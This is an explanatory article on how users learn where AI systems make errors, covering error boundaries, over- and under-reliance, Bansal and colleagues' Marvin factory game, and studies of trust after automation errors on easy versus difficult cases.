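# Predictable AI errors and users' mental models of AI competence

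## What an error boundary is and why accuracy alone does not decide how a team does

A mental model of AI competence is a user's belief about which inputs an artificial intelligence (AI) system will get right. Doctors, loan officers, programmers and people who ask a chatbot everyday questions all need one, because they have to decide what to do with the system's answers. Researchers study how people form these beliefs, how the beliefs go wrong, and why two systems with the same accuracy can leave their users with very different results. Much depends on whether a system fails on cases that users can learn to spot or fails without warning.

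In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe the basic setting as a repeating cycle. The AI receives an input, such as a patient's record, and recommends an action, which may be wrong. The person looks at both the input and the recommendation, then either accepts the recommendation or overrides it and makes their own decision. The person then receives a reward or a loss, and can learn from this feedback when to accept. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to place a patient in a special and costly outpatient programme, with advice from a classifier that predicts readmission to hospital.

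The setting is a simplification. A real doctor may let a recommendation partly shift her opinion, and feedback is often late or missing. If she enrols the patient and he stays well, she may never find out whether he would have stayed well anyway.

### The error boundary and the user's picture of it

The error boundary separates the inputs an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and the AI's answer *h(x)* and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if it is not. People easily confuse it with the decision boundary, which separates the AI's outputs from one another. In the hospital example, the decision boundary separates the patients the classifier predicts will return from those it predicts will not. The error boundary separates the patients it classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, who can be on either side of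 the decision boundary.

The user's mental model is a guess at that function. Bansal and colleagues write it as *m*, which takes an input *x′* and returns whether the user trusts the AI to get it right. The input *x′* contains only what the user can see. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his tablets, which the electronic record omits, and the classifier may use trends in measurements that the doctor has not studied. Two patients who look alike to her can then have different inputs to the classifier, which may be right about one and wrong about the other for no reason she can see. A more detailed mental model would give a probability instead of a yes or no, and could take into account the AI's answer and stated confidence.

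The term "mental model" comes from psychology. Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality in the mind, and Philip Johnson-Laird developed a theory of mental models in the early 1980s. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) describes them as simplified, partial pictures that people build through experience and keep because they work well enough. One of its examples, from the psychologist Donald Norman, is a person who presses a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary, a harmless habit based on a wrong idea of how the machine works.

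Someone who doesn't know how a calculator works still knows when it will give a wrong answer, which is practically never. A user deciding whether to accept or override an AI's answer needs to know when the system errs, which is separate from knowing how it works. An engineer can know a language model's architecture in detail and still be unable to predict which question it will get wrong. An explanation of the AI's reasoning may not help either, since it may describe how the system reached its answer without showing when such answers fail, and checking it may take as long as solving the problem.

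The limits of a calculator are easy to learn because calculators behave as people expect. Current AI systems have what researchers call a jagged frontier, meaning that they can do some tasks but fail at others that look equally hard to people. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing whether the frontier matches what the user expected beforehand from how clearly the user perceives it. An unexpected frontier can still become clear with enough experience, but this takes more observations because the user cannot generalise from what people find easy.

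### Two ways to be wrong about the AI

Where a user's mental model differs from the error boundary, the user either over-relies on the AI by accepting a wrong answer or under-relies on it by rejecting or rechecking a right one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

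Rejecting a correct AI answer and acting on an incorrect one rarely do equal harm. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a community health worker who consults a chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues, so at worst the chatbot has added nothing. If she acts on an incorrect one, she may give the wrong dose. This reasoning seems right where there is a decent fallback, but it is less convincing where the AI catches things that staff miss, since rejecting a correct answer can then leave an illness untreated.

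### One hundred receipts

Suppose an AI reads the amounts on 100 scanned receipts and gets 80 of them right. A clerk sees each receipt with the AI's reading. Accepting a right reading earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16. The clerk can also override and type in the amount herself, which always gives the correct figure but takes so much time that she earns nothing on that receipt. (The payoffs are those of a game in *Beyond Accuracy*; the receipts are only an illustration.)

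If all 20 errors fall on handwritten receipts and the AI reads every printed one correctly, a clerk who has noticed this overrides the handwritten ones and accepts the other 80, earning 80 × 4 cents, or $3.20. If the AI is equally accurate but its 20 errors fall on receipts that look like all the others, she can't tell which ones to override, and accepting everything earns her 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents.

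There are also outcomes in between, when the clerk's picture of the errors is partly correct:

| What the clerk does | Right readings she accepts | Wrong readings she accepts | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | $0 |
| Overrides exactly the 20 errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Overrides 40 receipts, including all 20 errors | 60 | 0 | $2.40 |
| Overrides only 10 of the 20 errors | 80 | 10 | $1.60 |
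| Overrides 20 receipts at random | 64 | 16 | $0 on average |

Twenty needless overrides cost her 80 cents, while ten errors she misses cost her $1.60. With these payoffs, she loses less money if her picture of the AI's weaknesses is too broad than if it is too narrow.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI has read a receipt correctly, given everything the clerk can see. Accepting the AI's reading earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents, and overriding it earns zero. A wrong acceptance loses 16 cents, as much as four correct ones earn, so accepting is better than overriding only when *p* exceeds 80%.

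Under this rule, if the AI reads faded receipts correctly 70% of the time, the clerk should override it on all of them, even though it is right about most. The *p* in the rule is the chance that the AI is right about the receipt at hand. If the AI gets every handwritten receipt wrong and all others right, *p* is 0 for handwritten receipts and 1 for the rest, so the clerk always knows whether to accept or override. If errors are equally likely on any receipt, *p* is 80% for every receipt, and accepting and overriding are equally good.

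Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the general version. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs *β*, solving the case oneself costs *λ* in effort, and the person who does so is right with probability *a*. Accepting is then worth *p* − *β*(1 − *p*), and solving is worth *a* − *β*(1 − *a*) − *λ*. Accepting is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

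The receipts fit this if one unit is 4 cents. The clerk is always right when she types the amount in (*a* = 1), the effort uses up the whole reward (*λ* = 1) and an error costs four rewards (*β* = 4), so the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. If the clerk mistyped one amount in ten, the threshold would drop to 70%. If typing took half the effort, it would rise to 90%. The derivation assumes that the person is equally good at all cases, chooses rationally and can treat the AI's stated confidence as its actual chance of being right. The last two assumptions are doubtful for real users.

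In their 2020 paper, Bansal and colleagues argue that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate. Suppose a second AI is right on 90 receipts out of 100, but its ten errors are impossible to anticipate. The clerk's best policy is to accept everything, which earns 360 − 160 cents, or $2.00. She made $3.20 with the less accurate AI, provided she had learned its weakness, and an AI with unforeseeable errors would have to be right 96 times out of 100 to match that. Or suppose the developers improve the first AI until it reads half of the handwritten receipts correctly. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the clerk gains nothing, because a handwritten receipt now has a 50% chance of being right, well under the threshold, so she still overrides all of them. Extra accuracy helps a user only on cases where she already accepts the AI's answer, or where the improvement is large enough to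 make her start accepting it.

All this assumes that the clerk has noticed the handwriting. How easily a user discovers such a group depends on its parsimony, meaning how few conditions it takes to describe where the AI fails, and its stochasticity, meaning how far the errors depart from any rule the user could state.

### How often it fails and where it fails

An accuracy figure measures how often the AI fails, but the clerk needs to know where it fails. In the last row of the table, a clerk who overrides 20 receipts at random accepts exactly 80% of the readings, which is the right overall proportion, yet on average she earns nothing.

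Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure this by comparing a real decision-maker with an ideal one who makes the best use of the available information. They split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Their definitions count only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, so they fit the receipts a little loosely, but the example still shows the split. The clerk who overrides 20 at random loses the whole $3.20, all of it from poor discrimination. The clerk who overrides 40 receipts, including every error, loses 80 cents, all of it from relying on the AI too little, because $2.40 is the most anyone can earn by accepting only 60 readings. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy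 may correct how much they rely on it, but it doesn't show them which answers to doubt.

Guo and colleagues also object to the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, which judge each decision in hindsight. The clerk who sensibly overrides all the faded receipts rejects seven correct readings in every ten, and the usual definitions count each of those rejections as under-reliance. The objection is sound, but hindsight definitions remain common, probably because anyone who knows the correct answers can apply them, whereas the alternative requires an estimate of what an ideal user would have done. Some measures don't take correctness into account. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. It measures how much people rely on the system, but not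 whether they rely on it in the right cases.

### Why a team needs someone who knows when to override

In the example, the team earns nothing if the clerk accepts every reading, which amounts to using the AI alone, or types in every amount, which amounts to working without it. A team's accuracy also depends on when the person overrides the AI. Suppose an AI correctly judges whether a scan shows a fracture on 80 scans out of 100, and a doctor does so on 70. The team's result can differ from the AI's only where the doctor overrides it. Say she does so 15 times. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If she corrects 10 errors and introduces 5, the team gets 85 scans right and beats both members. If she corrects 5 and introduces 10, it gets 75, which is worse than the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi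 (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general result that when the AI is more accurate and the team keeps any answer on which both agree, the team beats both members if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. When the person is more accurate, the same condition applies to the cases in which she gives way to the AI.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning a person's and an AI's probabilities into a decision, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident, will in some situations do worse than the weaker party alone, unless it essentially always follows the same party. This holds even if both parties are calibrated, so that things to which a party gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration holds over all of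 a doctor's cases together, so when she is 95% sure, she may be right much less often in the cases where the AI disagrees with her. The one exception is complete certainty, which leaves room for a person who overrides only obvious mistakes. A fixed rule may still do well in a given hospital, but to know whether it will, somebody has to learn where each party tends to be right.

Teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 effect sizes for which researchers had also measured the AI alone, the combination trailed the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. The same team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and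 AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern for mostly older kinds of AI. These averages cover very different tasks, and AI agents did the searching and coding for the 2026 analysis with only small human checks. Users' ignorance of the error boundary is one of several possible causes of the shortfall, but neither analysis shows that it was responsible.

To test it, researchers have to observe people as they guess where an AI will succeed or fail. In laboratory games, they build the AI themselves, so they know its error boundary exactly and can check whether people were right to accept each answer, but the task is artificial. Others ask people to predict, question by question, where a real language model will succeed. Experiments with consultants, nurses, recruiters and programmers are closer to ordinary work, but nobody knows the whole boundary there, and researchers mostly compare the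 quality of the results with and without the AI. Researchers also study whether people keep checking the AI once errors become rare, and what happens to their mental models when the system is updated.

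## A factory game in which players learn when an AI errs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used a game to test whether people can learn an AI's error boundary. Players can make money only by learning it. Box-like objects pass along an assembly line, and the player labels each one "defective" or "not defective". An AI called Marvin recommends a label, which the player can accept. The player can instead press a "compute" button, which always produces the right label but earns nothing. The payoffs are the same as for the receipts, so accepting pays only when Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right.

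Players can't become good at the job, because the program decides at random which objects are defective. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a workshop paper about the same game, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) explain that this was deliberate, since a study in a real workplace might largely measure differences in the experts' experience and not how they deal with the AI. Players see some of an object's features, such as its colour, shape and size, but not its contents, while Marvin receives all the features. After each decision the player sees the result. At first Marvin is right 80% of the time, like the receipt reader, so a player who makes steady profits can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

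For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. They dropped the quarter of workers with the lowest scores to remove people who clicked without trying.

### The player who learned about small circles

On average, players got better with practice. The researchers compared what players earned in each round with what an ideal player, who knows exactly where Marvin fails, would have earned. The gap was widest early in the game and in rounds where Marvin erred, and it shrank as the game went on. Players could narrow it only by treating different objects differently, not by trusting Marvin more or less in general. When Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting everything, computing everything and tossing a coin all leave a player an average of 3.2 cents per round behind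 the ideal.

The paper follows one worker through a version with three visible features, in which Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. She accepted Marvin's answer on a small red circle, lost money, and then began overriding Marvin on small red circles. She lost money on small blue circles at least three times before she learned to override those as well. Later she made another mistake on a small red circle. After that she overrode Marvin on small circles of both colours and made no more mistakes. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

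Bansal and colleagues call her early rule "over-fitted", meaning that it left out some of the cases where Marvin fails. An "over-generalised" rule includes cases where Marvin is right, as hers would have if she had decided that Marvin fails on all small objects. A player can make both mistakes at once by generalising too early from the wrong feature.

These mistakes cost players different amounts. Suppose that size, colour and shape each have two equally common values, so that a quarter of all objects are small circles. A player with the right rule then earns 3 cents per object on average. One who overrides everything small earns 2 cents, and one who overrides only small red circles earns 1 cent. A player who loses money on a small red circle, blames the colour and overrides everything red loses half a cent per object, which is worse than pressing "compute" every time.

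This worker took so long partly because she had to discover that colour was irrelevant, which a loss on one small red circle can't show. She had to lose on both colours and connect the losses. However, the researchers inferred her rule from her choices without asking what she believed, so her second slip on a small red circle could have been a lapse of attention.

### Rules with more parts

The researchers wrote each of Marvin's failure rules as a logical formula built from literals. A literal is one feature with one value, such as "red". Literals joined by "and" form a conjunction, such as "red and square", and a rule can contain several conjunctions joined by "or". In the hospital example, a classifier might fail on older patients with high blood pressure or younger patients with low blood pressure, which makes two conjunctions of two literals each. The researchers define a rule as more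 parsimonious when it has fewer conjunctions and literals.

Players may notice a rule about colour more easily than one about size. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers gave different workers rules of the same form but with different contents, so that one player's Marvin failed on red squares and another's on blue circles.

With two literals per conjunction, players scored higher when the rule had one conjunction than when it had two. A second conjunction can make the rule harder to learn. In the rule "red and square, or small and circle", for example, shape is part of both halves, but players can't predict errors from shape alone, because Marvin fails on as many squares as circles if the features are evenly mixed. And if Marvin makes the same number of errors overall, each half of the rule accounts for only some of them, so players have fewer examples from which to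 learn each half.

The number of literals had the opposite effect. For a given number of visible features, scores rose as the rule gained literals, even though a longer rule is less parsimonious by the paper's own definition. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors "become more specific". In the workshop paper, however, they write that workers find boundaries with fewer literals easier to learn. The advice to build AI with parsimonious error boundaries therefore rests on the result for conjunctions.

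Scores generally fell as players could see more features of each object, which the paper calls higher task dimensionality. One reason is that players have more possible rules to consider. If each feature has two values, there are 26 possible rules made of a single conjunction with three features and 242 with five. Each feature can take either value or be absent from the rule, and at least one must be present.

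Both of these trends would make sense if players do worse when more of the visible features have nothing to do with Marvin's errors. Adding a feature to the display without changing the rule gives the player one more feature to rule out, while adding a literal to the rule without changing the display leaves one fewer. The worker's story fits this reading, because her first guess would have been right if the rule had been longer and Marvin had failed only on small red circles.

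### When the rule has exceptions

In those versions, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. The paper gives several reasons why the errors of real systems rarely follow a rule so exactly. A model that generalises well may get some cases near its decision boundary wrong in order to stay simple. Two cases may look the same to the user but be represented differently in the model, like the doctor's two patients. The outcome may also be partly random or depend on unrecorded factors.

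To imitate this, the researchers varied the chance that Marvin errs on an object outside the rule and the chance that it errs on one inside it. They tried four settings: (0, 1), (0, 0.85), (0, 0.7) and (0.15, 0.85). In the first, Marvin errs on every object inside the rule and on no others. The table also shows what a player earns on average by accepting Marvin's answer, calculated from the payoffs.

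| Chance of error outside the rule | Chance of error inside the rule | Accepting outside the rule earns | Accepting inside the rule earns | Share of players choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 cents | −16 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 0% | 85% | 4 cents | −13 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 0% | 70% | 4 cents | −10 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 15% | 85% | 1 cent | −13 cents | Stayed near 50% |

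Players coped when Marvin sometimes succeeded in cases where it usually failed, but they hardly improved when it also occasionally failed in cases where it usually succeeded. Guessing at random between the two buttons would give 50%.

Part of the explanation is probably how much a player can learn from each error. When Marvin errs only on objects that fit the rule, every error is a reliable clue, and a player who becomes wary of everything that resembles a past failure will end up near the right rule. In the last setting, errors can mislead because Marvin also errs on objects that don't fit the rule. If a fifth of the objects fit it, about 41% of the errors a player sees fall outside it.

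The settings also differ in how much a player can earn by understanding Marvin. In all four, the best policy is to accept outside the rule and override inside it. But in the last setting Marvin is right 85% of the time outside the rule, barely above the 80% at which accepting starts to pay, so each acceptance there earns 1 cent on average instead of 4. Over 100 rounds, again with a fifth of the objects inside the rule, a player with a perfect picture of Marvin earns 80 cents, compared with $3.20 in the tidy version. A player who presses "compute" every time earns nothing in either case, so giving up costs her a quarter as much in the last setting.

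Even a player who has worked out the rule would struggle to see that accepting is worth it. She would have to see about 200 objects outside the rule to distinguish a Marvin that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 80%, with the usual margin of two standard errors. Players in the update experiment on the same platform had 150 rounds in all. Overriding everything is a reasonable policy for a player who isn't sure, but the analysis would count her choices outside the rule as wrong.

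The 50% result mixes at least two effects, the difficulty of finding the rule and the small gain from using it. Incentives can't fully explain the result, since accepting inside the rule still loses 13 cents on average, which gives players plenty of reason to learn what to avoid. A fairer test would have raised the reward for accepting a right answer to about 7.5 cents in the last setting, so that accepting outside the rule earned 4 cents on average, as in the other three.

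Bansal and colleagues also find that noise makes it harder for players to trust Marvin even when it errs only inside the rule. As an example, they note that the (0, 0.7) setting had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players trusted it. If those rounds showed objects inside the rule, the players were behaving sensibly, because Marvin is right about such objects only 30% of the time and accepting its answers loses 10 cents on average. The refusals look like under-reliance in hindsight, but Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance that way.

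### Was Marvin equally accurate in every version?

The paper concludes that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can produce different team performance. For the noise settings this can't be the whole description. Marvin's error rate depends on the two chances of error and on how many objects fit the rule. If that last number stays the same, accuracy changes from one setting to the next. If accuracy stays the same, the number has to change:

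| Setting (error outside, inside) | Accuracy if 20% of objects fit the rule | Share of objects that must fit the rule for 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 80% | 20% |
| (0, 0.85) | 83% | 24% |
| (0, 0.7) | 86% | 29% |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 71% | 7% |

Either way, the conditions differ in more than noise. If 20% of objects fitted the rule in every condition, the players who failed to learn had the least accurate Marvin. If Marvin's accuracy was always 80%, those players saw an object that fitted the rule about once in 14 rounds, and about 70% of Marvin's errors involved other objects. It would be surprising if many people had learned a rule under those conditions.

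The experiments on conjunctions and literals raise the same doubt, though here the researchers could easily have kept accuracy equal, because the platform lets them set Marvin's accuracy separately from the rule. They evidently set it separately in the update experiment, where adding one condition to a rule cut Marvin's error rate from 20% to 15%. With evenly mixed two-valued features, the added condition would otherwise have halved the error rate.

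The mix of features matters because the researchers measured performance by total score. If they had left the features evenly mixed, Marvin would have failed on a quarter of the objects under "red and square" and on half of them under the rule with two conjunctions. A player who knew the rule perfectly would have earned 3 cents per object in the simpler version and 2 in the other, so the scores would have differed even if everybody had learned everything. Adding literals would have raised scores without any learning. With one, two and three literals, Marvin would have been right 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the time, and someone who accepted every answer would have gone from losing 6 cents per object to earning 1.5. Reporting each score as a share of what a perfect player could earn would have solved most of this problem.

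The result for visible features is more reliable. Showing the player a feature that plays no part in the rule doesn't change how often Marvin fails, whatever the mix of objects, so lower scores there do point to harder learning. That is enough to support the paper's main claim that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a team performs, although the evidence on noise and rule length is less clear than it appears in the conclusion.

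### The players who were left out

Dropping the lowest quarter of scores leaves about 19 people per version. Researchers need some way to exclude online workers who click at random for the money, but the score is also what this experiment measures. Someone who tried hard and never found the rule also has a low score, as does someone who always pressed "compute" because she didn't trust her own guesses. When the share of players choosing correctly reaches 100%, this may therefore be only three quarters of the people who played.

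The cut's effect on comparisons between versions is harder to predict. If random clickers were equally common in every version, removing a fixed quarter of players does little harm. If more players failed honestly in a difficult version than in an easy one, the cut removed more of them from the difficult version, and the true difference between the versions is larger than the reported one. The cut is therefore a bigger problem for estimates of how well people learn Marvin's errors than for findings about which errors are easier to learn. A check that didn't depend on the score, such as a question with an obvious answer or a minimum time per decision, would have avoided the problem.

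### What the factory leaves out

Players of the game can judge Marvin only by its record on similar objects, because the right labels are random and one answer looks as plausible as the other. A doctor, by contrast, can often see that an AI's recommendation makes no sense for a patient, so the game probably understates what experienced people could do with the same AI. Expertise can also mislead, though, because experts may expect the AI to fail on the cases they consider hard. Players came to Marvin with no such expectations. The game also gives players a perfect fallback at a fixed price and immediate feedback, and few jobs offer either.

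The failure rules also make the players' task easier. Bansal and colleagues built the rules from "and" and "or" so that they could vary complexity in measured steps, and they point out that any other form would have required more assumptions about how people picture the rule. As a result, every rule uses words the player already knows, such as "small" and "circle". A trained classifier's errors follow patterns left by its training, and there may be no short way to describe those patterns using features its users can see. Most real systems also make some errors that fit no rule a user could state, so the setting in which players stayed near 50% probably resembles ordinary use most closely.

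The paper advises developers to aim for simple error boundaries with few exceptions, and to cut features that improve the model's accuracy less than they harm the user's understanding. It concedes that these aims can conflict, because a simpler boundary may have more exceptions. It also suggests that a small sacrifice of accuracy can often be worth the improvement in teamwork. That is plausible, and the receipts show how it could happen, but none of the game's versions compared a more accurate Marvin with unpredictable errors to a less accurate one with predictable errors. More modestly, the paper proposes a scratchpad that records Marvin's failures as they happen, which would have shown red and blue circles together to the worker who took so long to connect them, and might allow users to cope with more complicated rules.

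### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the Marvin experiments directly, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper in the July 2026 proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. Other recent studies vary things that the game held constant. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how well users judge a system's reliability as they see more of it and as its errors become more or less noticeable. In Marvin's factory, every accepted error was hard to miss because it immediately cost 16 cents. Anthis and colleagues gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less, but the researchers left for future work whether it matters how easily people can learn a pattern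 of errors.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that the Marvin study never measured what players believed and used their performance as a stand-in. This is also a weakness, because a player can understand Marvin fairly well and still press "compute" when the gain from accepting is too small to bother with, as the last noise setting shows.

In their own experiment, run in January 2023, 203 workers on Mechanical Turk answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and maths. After each set they estimated how many questions they and a partner had each got right. The partner was either another person or an AI system, and the researchers matched the two for accuracy on each topic. Two thirds of the workers saw the true scores after every set, and their estimates adjusted quickly over the first four to six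 sets and only slowly afterwards. In those first sets they had met each topic once or twice, so they had probably learned more about the partner's general level than about its strengths and weaknesses.

Workers who never saw the scores had only their prior assumptions to go on. On average, they put another person 0.8 points above themselves out of 12, and the AI 3 points above themselves. Kelly and colleagues find that, across the whole experiment, people expected the AI to do better than other people and to vary less from one type of problem to another.

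## A detection aid that missed easy targets and lost its users' trust

In Marvin's factory, every object was equally hard to judge. In real work, people usually have some idea which cases are easy, and they notice when a machine gets one wrong. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied how such mistakes affect users' trust. Participants had to detect targets with the help of an automated aid, and the researchers controlled which trials the aid got wrong.

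In Study 1, some participants had an aid that missed targets on trials people find easy, and others had one that missed them on difficult trials. In Study 2, the aid erred either on difficult trials alone or on both difficult and easy ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms (reports of a target that isn't there).

In both studies, participants who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall than participants whose aid erred only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

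The disagreement on difficult trials is surprising. In Study 1, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss the difficult ones, so its users were rejecting good advice on those trials. In Study 2, if both aids made the same number of errors overall, the one that also failed on easy trials made fewer errors on difficult trials. If its easy errors were additional, the two aids were equally good on difficult trials. Either way, users had no reason to trust the aid that failed on easy trials less there.

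### What the distrust costs

Suppose there are 100 trials, half easy and half difficult, and a person working alone gets all the easy ones right and 30 of the 50 difficult ones. Two aids are each right on 80 trials. One makes all its errors on easy trials and the other makes all of them on difficult trials. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

| What the person does | Right answers with the aid that errs on 20 easy trials | Right answers with the aid that errs on 20 difficult trials |
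|---|---|---|
| Decides everything alone | 80 | 80 |
| Follows the aid on everything | 80 | 80 |
| Decides easy trials alone, follows the aid on difficult ones | 100 | 80 |

The aid that makes errors on easy trials is more useful, because the person can catch those errors herself and needs help only on difficult trials, where this aid is reliable. The other aid makes errors on the same trials she does. If the easy errors make her ignore the first aid on difficult trials too, she gives up 20 right answers.

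Madhavan and colleagues attribute the poorer performance to a shift in the participants' decision criterion. In signal detection theory, the criterion is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target, which is separate from how well the person can tell a target from its background. Participants whose aid had made easy errors lowered their criterion, so they reported targets more readily.

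Lowering the criterion can make a person less accurate even if her eyesight is as good as before. Suppose she finds 69% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 31% of the empty displays. If half the displays contain a target, she is right 69% of the time. If she lowers her criterion by one standard deviation of the evidence, she finds 93% of the targets but also reports one on 69% of the empty displays, so she is right only 62% of the time.

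Someone whose aid misses targets has good reason to report more of them herself, while someone whose aid raises false alarms has reason to report fewer. The two kinds of error had similar effects, so the participants were probably discounting the aid's advice in general rather than correcting for its particular fault. Trust also seems to depend little on the kind of error in another target-recognition experiment, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, where people trusted equally reliable aids equally, whether their false-alarm rates were high or low.

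### When an easy error is a fair warning

The proposed explanation is that people who see the aid miss a target they could spot themselves conclude that it can't detect harder ones. Economists have since turned this inference into a formal model. The inference works well when judging other people, since a pupil who gets 7 + 5 wrong won't be able to do long division.

An error on an easy trial can also be a sign that a machine will do worse on difficult ones, if a single fault, such as a dirty lens or a broken connection, causes both kinds of error. Suppose that 95 aids in 100 work properly, erring on 2% of easy trials and 20% of difficult ones, and the other five have a fault that makes them wrong on half of both the easy and the difficult trials. After one error on an easy trial, the chance that the aid is faulty rises from 5% to 57%, and its expected accuracy on difficult trials falls from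 79% to 63%. After one error on a difficult trial, the chance of a fault rises only to 12%, and expected accuracy on difficult trials falls only to 77%. A user who gets 70% of difficult trials right alone would therefore do better to stop following the aid on those trials after the easy error, but not after the difficult one.

She should also change her mind quickly, because three right answers in a row on difficult trials bring the aid's expected accuracy back above 70%. But to do that she has to find out that the answers were right, and she can't check difficult trials by looking. Without feedback, her first suspicion, though reasonable, can last indefinitely.

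The inference fails when the aid's abilities have a different source from the user's. An infrared sensor may detect a camouflaged vehicle that nobody can see and miss a cold one parked in the open. That miss is a reason to doubt the sensor on cold vehicles, but not on camouflaged ones. Madhavan and colleagues suggest telling operators specifically what an aid can't do, so that they can weigh its accuracy against their own. In the example above, a person who knows that the aid fails only on easy trials could get 100 right.

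### Expecting machines to be perfect

People often expect a machine to make almost no mistakes. Psychologists call this expectation the "perfect automation" schema, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives it as a reason people often underestimate an imperfect aid's reliability. People don't expect perfection of a human partner, so their trust falls more steeply after a machine's failure than after a person's, according to the research reviewed in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*. Kelly and colleagues' trivia players had similarly high expectations, rating an unfamiliar AI well above themselves.

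High expectations explain why one error damages trust so much, but not why an easy error damages it more than a difficult one. Someone who expects no errors should be equally disappointed by both. The schema explains the difference only when combined with the inference about difficulty, or with the simpler possibility that users never notice the difficult errors.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or of a less accurate human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers found that this happens because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

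This choice is cruder than the one in the detection studies, because participants had to accept all of one party's forecasts and couldn't use the algorithm while overruling its worst mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people were considerably more likely to use an algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. That freedom doesn't always protect trust, though. Participants in the detection studies could disagree with their aid, and they still trusted it less after it made errors on easy cases.

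### Failures count for more than successes

To follow trust from one moment to the next, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people a memory test. Participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to say, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen. They chose, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, chose again, and learned whether their final choice was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The average changes were these:

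| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Person's final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust two to four times as much as a success raised it, so trust grows only if the aid errs on fewer than about a quarter of trials. The final trust ratings roughly fit this, averaging 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

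A fair observer would also lose more trust after an aid's error than she gained after a success, so this pattern alone doesn't show a bias against machines. If she keeps a running average of the aid's record and it stands at 80%, an error lowers the average four times as far as a success raises it, because the error is further from what she expected. The gap in Yang and colleagues' data is no bigger than that. Their better evidence of irrationality is that trust fell less after an error when the person still ended up with the right answer (3.7 points, against 5.0 otherwise), although the aid had been just as wrong.

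Yang and colleagues also tested something close to the easy-error effect. They expected a failure to reduce trust more when the person could do the task alone. Trust fell by 5.0 points in that case and 4.2 otherwise, a difference that was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.07). Even this is doubtful support for the effect, because the people whose trust fell by 5.0 points had given up a right answer on the aid's advice, which is annoying whatever the difficulty. People who knew the answer and kept to it are closer to somebody who watches an aid miss an obvious target, and their trust fell by only 3.7 points, the smallest drop of all.

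These are all ratings of trust, and users don't always act on their trust. But Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found the same asymmetry in behaviour. Their participants supervised a simulated system with an aid that identified faults. The aid's failures affected trust and complacency (too little checking of the aid) more strongly than its correct recommendations did.

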